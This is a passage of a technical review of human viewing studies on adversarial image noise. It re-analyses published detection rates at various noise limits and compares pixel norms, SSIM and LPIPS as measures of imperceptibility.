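*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies large, obvious noise that stops people from recognising an object while a classifier still labels it correctly. Its test page shows people one image at a time and asks them to choose a category or press "cannot tell". This tests whether people can recognise the object, not whether they notice faint noise.

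Borji did test people with it, but only five, who gave 260 usable judgements on small photographs from ten categories. Without noise, they named 85% correctly. At the two greatest noise strengths, they answered "cannot tell" in about 80% of trials and were correct in 8% to 9%, close to the 10% that guessing would give. These percentages correspond to 35 trials in which they attempted only seven names and got three right. That is far too few to conclude anything, but it shows again why accuracy should be reported with the number of undecided answers, since accuracy alone would suggest that people were guessing.

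Some features of the page would suit tests of faint noise. Nobody sees the same photograph at two noise strengths, and a comparison set contains random noise of the same 2-norm, so researchers can tell whether people react to the adversarial pattern or to any noise of that size. The attention checks would have to change, though. Borji uses the clean images as attention checks and drops people who name too few of them correctly. In a test of whether noise is visible, dropping people who misjudge clean images would remove those with the most false alarms and make the remaining group look more sensitive than it is.

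### Screens, time, training and attention

Whether people see the noise can depend on how large each pixel appears to them, so a test needs a known screen and viewing distance. *Cuid* (2020), a study of picture quality, used a 19-inch screen at its native resolution of 1920 × 1080 pixels, viewed from about 60 cm in constant light, which gives about 48 pixels per degree. *Comparison of Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (2020) also matched images to the screen's pixels but let people zoom in and move closer. Free zoom suits a claim that nobody can find the noise however hard they look, but not a claim about ordinary viewing, because each person sees the noise at a different size.

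Experimenters lose most of this control in online tests. They can still serve PNG files, switch off resizing in the page and record the size at which the browser displays each image. Participants can also hold a bank card against the screen and adjust an outline to match it, which gives the pixel size but not the viewing distance.

Viewing time should match the claim too. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* showed each pair for two seconds, while *Comparison of Image Quality Models* set no time limit. Two-second exposures can support a claim about what people see at a glance, but people with more time to inspect details, such as a corner of the sky, may find noise they would miss at a glance.

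People learn what to look for from training examples. The 330 people surveyed in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* saw two before they began. Observers who have seen the noise at full gain know that it is a fine speckle and will search the plain areas for it. Such training is appropriate for testing whether anyone could find the noise, but not whether unprepared people would notice it. Either way, the training photographs should not reappear in the test, a rule that *Cuid* followed.

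Seeing a photograph more than once also helps people, because they can compare versions from memory, as they could in the 330-person survey. The simplest solution is to show each person only one version of each photograph and rotate the versions between people. *AVA* (2023), a paper on altering fake faces to escape detection software, used a separate group of 20 people for each of three questionnaires so that similar pairs wouldn't influence their decisions. The third answer people could choose was "both real", which differs from "both the same" because a person can see that two faces differ and still think both are real.

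Long sessions tire people, and tired observers miss faint noise. *Cuid* divided 600 images into four sessions with a day's break between them, and *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* limited each person to 50 trials.

Online participants may also click through without looking, which makes any noise seem invisible. *Comparison of Image Quality Models* included five pairs with an obvious right answer to catch this. Fazlija and colleagues mix in badly distorted images and images with written instructions to choose a particular answer, and they recommend excluding people who average 2.5 seconds or less per image. Experimenters should set such rules before looking at the results and report how many people they excluded, because a loose rule makes noise seem less visible, while a strict one can leave only the most observant participants.

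## What observers saw at the usual noise strengths

Attack papers commonly limit the noise to 8 or 16 levels, and several groups have tested whether people can see noise of that strength. Their results seem to conflict. At 8 levels, people identified over 80% of the altered images in one survey but only 27.4% in another test. Earlier estimates don't resolve the conflict, because some relied on the researchers' own judgment of the images and others used scales that are hard to compare.

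### Estimates from 2015 to 2020

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), Luo, Boix and colleagues gave an early estimate of when adversarial noise becomes visible. They judged this themselves by looking through a few hundred altered ImageNet photographs, each 224 or 227 pixels wide. They put the threshold at about 15 for noise made with the fast gradient sign method, and at 100 for the largest change made by a second attack. These figures must be in pixel levels, because 100 is too large for a scale from 0 to 1.

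The second attack concentrated its noise on the object instead of spreading it over the picture. The noise became visible at an average change of about 15 levels, the same as for the sign method, although its largest change was then about 100 levels. For these two attacks, the average change therefore predicted visibility much better than the largest change did.

Luo and colleagues describe noise above the threshold of 15 as slightly visible "in almost all cases", so the threshold is not where noise first becomes visible. Photographs with plain areas may show it at much lower strengths. Luo and colleagues call their values rough and say the values depend heavily on the image and the network.

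*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (Shah, Jain and colleagues, 2019) studies programs that locate a person's joints in a photograph. It extends an earlier workshop paper and adds a viewing test with 36 participants and 31 pairs of images. Each pair showed the original on the left and the altered image on the right, with a noise limit of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 levels. Participants rated a pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that wasn't annoying, and 3 if the difference was annoying.

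Shah and colleagues report the mean rating at each limit, along with the probabilities that a random person finds the noise in a random image perceptible or annoying. They calculated these probabilities by fitting a bell curve to the ratings. The published values match the parts of the curve above 2 and above 3, but both cutoffs are too high, because a rating of 2 already means that the person saw a difference, and 3 was the highest rating anyone could give. At 16 levels, for example, the mean rating was 2.54, which requires at least 54% of the ratings to be 3, yet the published probability of "annoying" is 25.4%.

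The mean and spread of the curve are enough to estimate the real shares. If M is the mean rating and s the standard deviation, then:

share of 3s = (s² + (M − 1)² − (M − 1)) / 2

share of 2s and 3s together = (M − 1) − share of 3s

At 8 levels, M is 1.96 and the published probabilities imply that s is about 0.80. With these values, about 30% of the ratings are 3s, and observers reported some difference in 66% of the ratings. The estimates in this table come from the same calculation and are not in the study.

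| Limit in levels | Mean rating | Perceptible, published | Perceptible, estimated | Annoying, published | Annoying, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.0% | 13% | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.1% | 14% | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17.3% | 39% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 47.9% | 66% | 9.7% | 30% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 77.9% | 88% | 25.4% | 66% |
| 32 | 2.86 | 97.8% | 97% | 36.7% | 88% |

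Shah and colleagues conclude that changes that aren't annoying can fool the networks, citing an attack with a limit of 8 levels. If nearly a third of the ratings at that limit were "annoying", then "not annoying" better describes a limit of 4 levels.

The estimates of 13% and 14% at the two lowest limits don't show that anyone saw the noise. Doubling its strength hardly changed the result, so some people may have reported differences they hadn't seen. Pairs of identical images would have shown how often this happened, but every pair in the test contained noise. The test also had only about five pairs for each limit, so one photograph with a large plain background could have shifted the result noticeably.

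In a UCLA master's thesis, *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, Quan (2020) tested whether people can see adversarial noise. The 165 participants, recruited online, viewed images one at a time and judged whether each was an original photograph or contained noise meant to fool an AI program. They knew that both kinds would appear. The test used 20 clean photographs and 800 altered versions, and each image received five judgements.

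Quan used four attacks and saved their images at successive stages. Boundary Attack starts with a picture of a different object and moves it step by step towards the original photograph while keeping the classifier fooled. Early versions can contain visible traces of the other picture. After about 50,000 steps, people called the Boundary Attack images altered almost as rarely as the clean photographs, and Quan concludes that people could hardly tell the two apart. The changes made by the other three attacks were easier to see.

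This is weaker evidence that the noise is invisible than the number of participants suggests. The false-alarm rate comes from only 100 judgements, five for each clean photograph. A rate of 20%, for example, would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points even if all the judgements were independent. Each person saw 24 or 25 images, of which fewer than one on average was clean, so people had little chance to learn what an unaltered photograph in the test looked like. Quan also plots the detection rates against the number of steps instead of the strength of the noise, so the rates can't be matched to a limit of 8 or 16 levels.

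In a second test, 21 volunteers saw an original photograph with two altered versions and chose the one that looked closer to the original. One version came from an attack that minimised the ordinary 2-norm, and the other from one that minimised Quan's own measure, which accounts for edges and textures. Of 420 answers, 52.1% favoured Quan's measure, 16.9% favoured the 2-norm and 31.0% were undecided. The result shows which version looked closer to the original, but people could have seen the noise in both.

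### The survey with bird photographs

The largest of these tests with stated noise limits is a 2025 survey of 330 people by Redgrave and Czajka, in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Each person saw ten photographs of birds, 224 by 224 pixels, at noise limits of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, and labelled each image as altered or not. The photographs came from a pool of 1,000, five for each of 200 species. Some participants saw noise computed to fool the network ResNet50, and the others saw noise computed to fool DenseNet121.

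Before they started, participants saw a clean image with an example of 8-level noise. They then saw another clean image with an example of one-level noise, to show them that the difference could be hard to see.

People identified over 80% of the images with 8-level noise and more than half of those with 4-level noise. They did poorly at 1 and 2 levels, and Redgrave and Czajka write that people almost always missed minimal noise. With 3,300 judgements at each strength, chance has little effect on these averages. At 80%, the margin of error is about 1.4 points if the judgements are independent, and perhaps 2 points allowing for repeated judgements by the same people. The survey is much less informative about individual photographs, because only about three people saw each one.

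Redgrave and Czajka give the false-alarm rate in a chart but not in their text. Their description of one-level noise suggests that the rate was low. If people almost always missed this noise, they rarely called those images altered, and they probably called clean images altered no more often. With a hit rate of 80% for 8-level noise, d′ would be 2.1 if the false-alarm rate was 10%, 1.7 if it was 20% and 1.4 if it was 30%. In each case, people could see the noise well.

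The weakest noise still defeated ordinary classifiers. On the same collection of bird images, one-level noise cut the accuracy of a ResNet50 from 73.7% to 0.15% and that of a DenseNet121 from 76.9% to 0.05%. Networks trained to withstand attacks were harder to fool. A ResNet50 given a standard form of this training correctly classified 34.6% of the clean images, 27.8% of those with one-level noise and 4.6% of those with 8-level noise. An attacker with full access to an ordinary classifier can therefore fool it with noise that people in the survey usually missed, but fooling a classifier trained to withstand attacks may require noise that they usually identified.

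Luo and colleagues found that their three networks still gave an acceptable answer for 10% to 20% of photographs when the noise was no more than slightly visible, and inferred that some images have no imperceptible adversarial noise. They had only the two attacks available in 2015. The results for birds come from a different collection and a stricter measure of accuracy, but they suggest that the earlier finding was due more to those attacks than to any general limit.

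Redgrave and Czajka argue that weak noise is the greater danger in systems with human operators, who could spot stronger noise. They add that even untrained operators could identify the cause of most failures at a noise strength of 8 levels. The survey doesn't support the second claim, because its participants had seen examples of the noise, knew they were looking for it and could compare several versions of the same bird. An operator who sees one altered photograph during ordinary work has none of these advantages.

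### The M-Attack-V2 tests

A year later, Zhao, Li and colleagues ran two viewing tests for *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, which presents an attack called M-Attack-V2. In the first, people saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". Zhao and colleagues averaged the results over ten groups of people but don't give the size of the groups. The rate for altered images had a standard deviation between groups of only 1.7 points at a noise strength of 16 levels, so each group probably had at least 30 members.

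| | Limit of 8 levels | Limit of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images called "perturbed" | 27.4% | 42% |
| Clean images called "perturbed" | 6.9% | 2% |
| d′ | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Correct answers expected without a bias | 67% | 82% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published rates. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered images passed the human check at 16 levels, even though people were looking for noise. But people's answers on the clean images show that they said "perturbed" only when they were fairly sure. When they did, they were right about 95% of the time at 16 levels and 80% at 8 levels. Observers with the same eyesight but no reluctance to say "perturbed" would have caught many more altered images.

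The calculation of d′ treats the noise as about equally visible in every image. People may instead have seen it clearly in some photographs and not at all in others. The published rates would then mean that the noise was visible in about 41% of the images at 16 levels and 22% at 8 levels, and that people guessed correctly on a few of the rest. Detection rates for each photograph would help decide between these explanations. Under either one, people could see some of the noise at both limits.

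The second test compared four attacks, all with a limit of 16 levels. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. They were told that exactly half were altered, although all of them were, and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. They selected 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, 30% of the M-Attack images and 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images.

These four rates have to average 50% because everyone selected 20 of the 40 images. The average would be the same if every image were covered in heavy static or if nobody could see any noise. The 32% for M-Attack-V2 therefore means only that people usually found other images in the set more suspicious, not that its noise went unnoticed 68% of the time.

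The test does give useful evidence about which attacks are easier to see. AnyAttack's noise was clearly the easiest to see, and the noise of M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 was harder to see than that of SSA-CWA. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two versions of M-Attack are equally hard to notice. The rates of 30% and 32% fit that conclusion, but with ten participants and standard deviations of 8 to 10 points, the test could easily have missed a difference of several points.

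### The results by noise limit

In this table, the percentages for Shah and colleagues are the estimates calculated above. Quan's test is missing because its results are not tied to a noise limit.

| Limit in levels | Test | Task | Image size in pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Redgrave and Czajka | One image, altered or not | 224 × 224 | Usually missed |
| 1 and 2 | Shah and colleagues | Rate the difference from the original | Not stated with the test | 13% and 14% reported a difference |
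| 4 | Redgrave and Czajka | One image, altered or not | 224 × 224 | More than half identified |
| 4 | Shah and colleagues | Rate the difference from the original | Not stated with the test | 39% reported a difference |
| 8 | Redgrave and Czajka | One image, altered or not | 224 × 224 | Over 80% identified |
| 8 | Zhao and colleagues | One image, altered or not | Not stated with the test | 27.4% identified, 6.9% false alarms |
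| 8 | Shah and colleagues | Rate the difference from the original | Not stated with the test | 66% reported a difference |
| About 15 | Luo and colleagues | Authors' own judgement | 224 × 224 or 227 × 227 | Slightly visible in almost all images |
| 16 | Zhao and colleagues | One image, altered or not | Not stated with the test | 42% identified, 2% false alarms |
| 16 | Zhao and colleagues | Select 20 of 40 altered images | Not stated with the test | 32% selected, where the average must be 50% |
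| 16 | Shah and colleagues | Rate the difference from the original | Not stated with the test | 88% reported a difference |
| 32 | Shah and colleagues | Rate the difference from the original | Not stated with the test | 97% reported a difference |

In each test that used several limits, people noticed stronger noise more often, except in the pose study, where the difference between 1 and 2 levels was negligible. This agrees with predictions from vision science. Noise of 16 levels might be visible even in leaves, which fits Luo and colleagues' estimate that noise of about 15 levels is visible in almost every photograph.

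No test with a usable comparison supports a general claim that noise of 8 or 16 levels is invisible. At 8 levels, even the lowest detection rate, 27.4%, is four times the false-alarm rate from the same test. The 8-level result from the test with altered face photographs is also evidence against that claim.

### Why the rates at 8 levels differ so much

Participants in the two single-image tests answered nearly the same question, yet their detection rates at 8 levels differ by more than 50 percentage points. Part of the gap could come from how readily people called an image altered, which can be roughly tested with the published numbers. Suppose Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw the noise no better than Zhao and colleagues' did, with a d′ of 0.9, and were only more willing to call an image altered. To identify 80% of the 8-level images, they would also have had to call about 48% of the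 clean images altered. They would then have called roughly half of the images with one-level noise altered too, which doesn't fit the statement that people almost always missed that noise.

Response habits can still explain some of the difference. If Zhao and colleagues' participants had given false alarms on 20% of clean images instead of 6.9%, their detection rate would have risen from 27.4% to about 52% at the same d′. To account for the rest of the gap, participants in the bird survey must have been able to see the noise better.

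One likely reason is the pattern of the noise. In the second M-Attack-V2 test, the same people selected 84% of one attack's images and about 30% of another's, although both attacks had the same 16-level limit. The bird survey used different attacks on different networks, so its 8-level images may have contained more visible noise than those of M-Attack-V2. Calculating the root-mean-square change and the energy at each spatial frequency for both sets of images would test this without new observers.

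The choice of photographs may also affect detection. Pictures of birds often have plain backgrounds, such as sky, water or blurred leaves, which do little to hide noise. If the background matters, detection rates in the survey should be higher for birds against plain backgrounds than for birds among twigs. Redgrave and Czajka could check this by grouping the existing answers by background. Few people saw each photograph, but there are enough answers in total for this comparison.

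People in the survey also had more help. They saw labelled examples of the noise before they began, while Zhao and colleagues mention only that their participants knew to look for it. They also saw each bird in five versions, so they could remember what a cleaner version looked like. If the survey recorded the order of the images, its data could be used to partly test the effect of memory. If memory helped, people should have detected 8-level noise less often when they saw that version first. The data can't show whether the examples helped, because everyone saw them.

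Image size is the hardest explanation to check afterwards, because neither test description gives the displayed size or the viewing distance. Even the observers' original answers may not be enough to estimate the effect of image size. A 224-pixel image shown at one screen pixel per image pixel is 5.6 cm wide on a monitor with 0.25 mm pixels. Enlarging the images would have made the noise easier to see, and shrinking them would have removed some of it.

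A new test could separate the effect of the noise pattern from that of the test conditions by adding both kinds of noise to the same photographs and showing them in the same way. If detection rates still differed widely, the pattern would be the main cause. If the rates were similar, most of the original difference must have come from the photographs, the examples, the repeated versions or the screens.

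## Whether a distance measure can stand in for the eye

The noise from one attack can be much easier to see than the noise from another, even when both have the same limit of 16 levels. Yet papers on attacks usually assume that an altered image looks like its original as long as the distance between them stays below a fixed value. Several groups have checked this assumption against human answers, both for pixel norms and for measures meant to imitate human vision.

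### Neither necessary nor sufficient

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) split the assumption that a distance measure can stand in for human judgments of similarity into two claims. A small distance is *necessary* for similarity if every image that looks like the original is close to it. It is *sufficient* if every image close to the original looks like it. If the first claim is false, attackers and defenders overlook changes that nobody would notice. If the second is false, a defender may train a classifier to give the old label to a picture that now shows something else.

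A slightly shifted or rotated picture can look much like the original and still be far from it under pixel norms. Sharif and colleagues point to small photographs of a dog and a horse that another group had moved and turned a little. The photographs still look much the same, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each had changed, and the largest change in each was at least 222 levels.

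To test the second claim, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to name what small images showed, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well as the classifier. The third group's images were about as far from the originals as the ordinary adversarial examples were. If people who see an altered image name it differently from people who see the original, the two images can't look alike.

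| Distance from the original | Correct names, unaltered | Correct names, altered to fool the classifier | Correct names, altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, under 5% of pixels changed on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Photographs, 2-norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Photographs, ∞-norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the misleading digits by hand, turning one digit into another by changing about 35 of the 784 pixels in each image. A limit on the number of changed pixels therefore doesn't guarantee that two images look alike.

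The photographs are weaker evidence about the limits in use today, because the noise was so strong. An ∞-norm of 0.1 is about 25 levels, and a 2-norm of 6 spread over 3,072 values is a root-mean-square change of about 28 levels. Sharif and colleagues took the 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had used it on rescaled data, where it may have meant a different number of levels. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower limit might be sufficient. They claim only that the limits in earlier papers would have allowed visible changes, not that the images in those papers were visibly altered.

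However, naming an image correctly shows only that a participant can recognise it. Sharif and colleagues conclude from the 89% in the second row that 6 is a reasonable limit for imperceptible noise. But a change of 28 levels should be obvious beside the original, especially since participants also saw each 32-pixel thumbnail enlarged two and four times.

### Raising the noise until it shows

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured visibility directly in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*. They first surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that these norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

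Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online. Each person viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, all 299 pixels wide, with ten directions for each photograph. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes, and participants raised or lowered its strength with the arrow keys. They submitted the image when it first looked different from the original, which they could return to at any time. In four extra trials, a picture turned into obvious noise at step 20, and the researchers kept only the 42 people who responded between steps 18 and 22 every time.

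Two directions came from attacks on the classifier Inception V3: the fast gradient sign method and an iterative attack. The other eight moved chosen colour values towards mid-grey, all by the same number of levels. They ranged from a single red value to all 268,203 values in the picture, and included scattered pixels, the area around the animal's eyes and boxes in the centre. An earlier version, which Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) called *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, gives more of the median thresholds:

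| Photograph | What changed | Noticed at (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | Whole picture, gradient-sign noise | 4 |
| Panda | Central box, 101 × 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | Whole picture, towards mid-grey | 9.5 |
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 31 |
| Panda | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 57.5 |
| Cat | Central box, 101 × 101 pixels | 12 |
| Cat | Central box, 8 × 12 pixels | 35 |
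| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Cat | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 62 |

The common limit of 8 levels allows some changes that people notice and excludes others that they don't. It allows gradient-sign noise on the panda, which people noticed at 4 levels, and excludes the small box on the cat, which they didn't notice until 35. Inception V3's label for the cat image changed from "cat" to "lynx" at 20 levels, so between 20 and 35 levels the image was misclassified without people noticing the change. A defence designed for changes of up to 8 levels would not cover this case. Raising the limit to 35 wouldn't help, because it would also allow the larger box on the same cat, which people noticed at 12.

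One comparison rules out every pixel norm as a stand-in for the eye. The two patterns of red values on the cat each change 288 values by the same amount, so at equal strength they have the same size under any norm. Yet people noticed the change around the eyes at 37 levels and the scattered one at 62. Sen and colleagues suspect that people look at the eyes first. The changed pixels around the eyes also lie close together and form a coarser pattern, which is easier to see.

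These thresholds come from a strict test, because participants had seen the original and watched the change grow in the same place. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector may never see the original. They also list the small number of photographs as a limitation and say they can't tell which measure would be correct. Participants used their own computers and tablets, so the size of a pixel in their visual field also varied.

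### The ratio of thresholds

If a measure matched human perception, all the just noticeable versions of a photograph would lie at the same distance from the original. Sen and colleagues therefore calculate:

κ = largest threshold distance / smallest threshold distance

A perfect measure has a κ of 1. If people notice one pattern at 4 levels and another at 56, κ for the ∞-norm is 14, which is about what Sen and colleagues found for each photograph. The ratios in this table use median thresholds and leave out trials in which people gave up at the maximum of 128 levels.

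| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞-norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| 2-norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| Last-layer network features, 2-norm | 512 | 683 | 381 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |

Leaving out those trials makes the least visible changes seem more visible than they were. Sen and colleagues also calculated the ratios from the first quartile of the thresholds, counting people who gave up as having an infinite threshold. For the ∞-norm, κ then rises to between 17 and 24. In the 2019 version, they compared the spread of threshold distances for each measure, and the 3-norm came closest to the human answers.

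The largest ratios depend heavily on the two patterns that changed a single red value, which about half of the participants never noticed. A change of *a* levels in *s* colour values has a p-norm of a · s^(1/p). Moving the whole panda picture by 9.5 levels therefore gives a 2-norm of 9.5 × √268,203, or about 4,920. For a single value, the 2-norm equals the change in levels, so the published ratio of 142.6 implies a median of 34.5 levels among those who noticed it. Without the single-value patterns, the published medians for the panda imply a 2-norm ratio of at least 9, while the ∞-norm ratio stays at about 14. The ranking of the norms therefore depends on which patterns the experiment includes, but none of the norms fits in either case.

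### How SSIM and LPIPS work

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images in small windows. In each window, it multiplies a score for average brightness, a score for contrast and a score for how well the two patterns match. It then averages the results over the picture, and identical images score 1. The contrast score is:

(2·σ₁·σ₂ + C) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the pixel values in the two windows, and C is a constant, usually 58.5 for 8-bit images. In a plain patch of sky, σ₁ is 0. Noise of ±8 levels raises σ₂ to 8, and the score falls to 58.5/122.5, or 0.48. In foliage with a standard deviation of 50 levels, the same noise lowers the product of all three scores only to about 0.99. SSIM therefore partly accounts for masking, while pixel norms don't.

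Averaging over the whole picture undoes part of this advantage. Sen and colleagues used windows of 7 by 7 pixels, so changing one pixel affects only 49 of about 86,000 windows and barely changes the average, however bright the pixel is. This helps explain the very large ratios for SSIM.

Sharif and colleagues give examples of SSIM failing in both directions. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face, but only 0.87 against the same portrait with added noise. The horse photograph scored 0.36 after its slight geometric change. Yet their experiment suggests that SSIM adds useful information to the pixel norm. In tests with photographs, they kept the pixel norm the same and steered one set of altered images towards high SSIM and the other towards low SSIM. People named the high-SSIM images correctly far more often.

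*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, lists SSIM and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) among the usual measures of imperceptibility. PSNR is the root-mean-square change expressed on a logarithmic scale. A root-mean-square change of 8 levels always gives 20 · log₁₀(255/8), or about 30 decibels, wherever the noise lies in the picture, so PSNR has the same faults as the 2-norm.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes the two images. Software records the outputs of several layers for each image. At every position in a layer, it rescales the values so that their squares add up to 1, and it then divides them by the square root of the number of positions so that large layers don't dominate. Joining all these values gives one long list, φ(x), for each image x. The distance is the 2-norm of the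 difference between the lists:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The original version also weights the values to fit human judgements of similarity.

### The study behind the correlation of 0.94

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested the unweighted version of LPIPS on adversarial images. Online participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image for a second, and said whether the two images were the same or different. Seven attacks, each at three strengths, produced the altered images. Two attacks limited the ∞-norm or the 2-norm, three altered the image's JPEG data, geometry or colours, and two limited LPIPS itself.

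The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. They called 7%, 11% and 39% of pairs different when ∞-norm noise was limited to 2, 4 and 8 levels, respectively. The 39% rate falls between the rates in the two single-image tests with the same limit. For attacks at their greatest strengths, rates ranged from 25% for one of the LPIPS attacks to 75% for the attack that changed colours.

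Laidlaw and colleagues then calculated the average LPIPS distance for each attack and compared it with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. A newer network, ResNet-50, did slightly worse, and even an untrained network did better than the 2-norm.

That correlation describes averages over many images. It shows that LPIPS can roughly rank attacks by how visible they are, but not that it can predict whether people will see the noise in a particular photograph. An attack's average LPIPS score can match the average human response even if LPIPS ranks the attack's individual images badly.

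A fixed LPIPS limit clearly didn't guarantee a fixed level of visibility. When the two attacks that limited LPIPS were both held to 0.5, people called 9% of the pairs from one attack different and 27% of those from the other. At a limit of 1, the rates were 25% and 45%. The attacks may have used different shares of the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the stronger attack as "remaining imperceptible" while it reduced their most robust classifier to 2.4% accuracy on photographs. They used the limit of 0.5 for that result, and at that limit people called 27% of the attack's pairs different, more than six times the rate for identical pairs.

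### Why network features did well in one study and badly in another

Sen and colleagues also compared network features, but their largest threshold was hundreds of times the smallest. They used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, which the network uses to choose a label. Adversarial noise is designed to change that choice, so it can change these features a lot while hardly changing the picture. For just noticeable versions of the macaw, the median feature distance was 1.8 for scattered red pixels and 13.6 for the iterative attack, which had targeted Inception V3 itself.

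Laidlaw and colleagues built their distance measure from five layers of AlexNet, including early ones that respond to local detail. Most of their attacks targeted other networks, without regard to AlexNet's features. An attack aimed at AlexNet might have produced a result less favorable to the measure.

Sen and colleagues also tested changes confined to single colour values or small boxes, for which a distance calculated over the whole picture is a poor guide to what people see. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test such isolated changes.

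The two studies set different standards, so their results don't contradict each other. The ratio depends on the two most extreme directions for one photograph, so a single pattern that the measure misjudges can move it far from 1. A correlation across attack averages can stay high even if the measure is badly wrong about one or two attacks. A direct comparison should be possible without new participants, because Sen and colleagues say they have published their data. Someone could calculate AlexNet-based LPIPS for the images that people submitted and see how far the ratio is from 1.

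### Other comparisons with human answers

The choice of images affects how well these measures perform. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), a little more than half of fifteen image-quality measures agreed well with viewers' scores. The best was MAD, or "most apparent distortion".

Fazlija and colleagues got much less encouraging results in 2025. They compared fifteen measures with people's ratings of individual images from six attacks that change colours or use image generators. The rank correlation for the best measure, TOPIQ, rarely exceeded 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For three of the attacks, the correlation was close to zero.

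This test is harder than a correlation between averages, and it is also unfair in one respect. Each measure compared the altered image with its original, but people saw only one image and rated how modified it looked. A repainted wall can differ greatly from the original and still look natural. Low correlations are therefore strong evidence that these measures can't predict whether people will notice an edit, but weaker evidence that they can't predict whether people could tell the two images apart side by side.

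A measure can also become less reliable when software optimises an image against it. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) describes a test in which 531 people chose the better image in each pair. Preprocessing raised the quality scores, as designed, but people preferred the images without it. Similarly, an attack that searches for the most damaging change within an LPIPS limit may find changes that people see easily but LPIPS underrates.

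Adversarial noise can also distort the measure itself. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes learned similarity measures as extremely brittle even to imperceptible changes. Measures built on networks trained to withstand noise matched people's choices better in two-choice similarity tests. But ranking images by similarity is a different task from predicting whether anyone will see a faint change.

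Some papers nevertheless treat LPIPS as if it had a universal threshold. In *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025), an altered image counts as similar to the original if the LPIPS distance is below 0.2, and the difference counts as clearly perceptible above 0.3. These cut-offs mean little unless the author names the network and version. Laidlaw and colleagues found that AlexNet gave distances about twice as large as ResNet-50, so the same pair of images could score below 0.2 with ResNet-50 and above 0.3 with AlexNet.

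### The case for keeping pixel norms

Pixel norms have practical advantages that don't depend on human vision. Anyone with the original and altered images can calculate the exact size of the change, and researchers can compare defences at the same limit without agreeing on which network to measure distance with, how to train it or which layers to use. It is also easy to keep an attack within an ∞-norm limit by clipping any larger pixel change to that limit.

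An LPIPS limit has no such simple rule for bringing images back within it, so Laidlaw and colleagues used approximate methods. In one test with the same classifier, attack and limit, accuracy was 45.2% with one method and 28.7% with the other. A robustness score under LPIPS can therefore partly reflect how well the attack software searches. This can also happen with pixel norms, but the software can enforce those limits exactly.

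Pixel norms also make proofs possible. In the simple weighted-sum model that Goodfellow and colleagues used, the weights and the noise limit determine how far the total can move. If the original total is further than that from the point where the answer changes, no perturbation within the limit can change the answer. Methods for real networks are more complicated, but they also need a precisely defined set of permitted changes. An LPIPS limit is harder to use in such a proof because a neural network computes the distance.

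Researchers can also use a pixel limit without claiming that people can't see the noise. If noise of 8 levels makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, the classifier has failed even if the noise is visible, because people can still see a panda. To test for such failures, the limit only has to be low enough that the correct label stays the same. Sharif and colleagues' hand-edited digits show that a pixel limit doesn't always ensure this, but noise of 8 levels is unlikely to change which animal people see in an ordinary photograph.

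The strongest argument against relying on pixel norms alone is that the resulting defence can be too narrow. Laidlaw and colleagues tested classifiers against five kinds of attack and counted an image as correct only if the classifier got it right under all five. Training against ∞-norm noise gave 0.5% accuracy and training against 2-norm noise gave 12.3%. Training with an LPIPS limit gave 32.5%, even though it included none of the five attacks. LPIPS can therefore help build a broader defence, even if it can't establish what people see.

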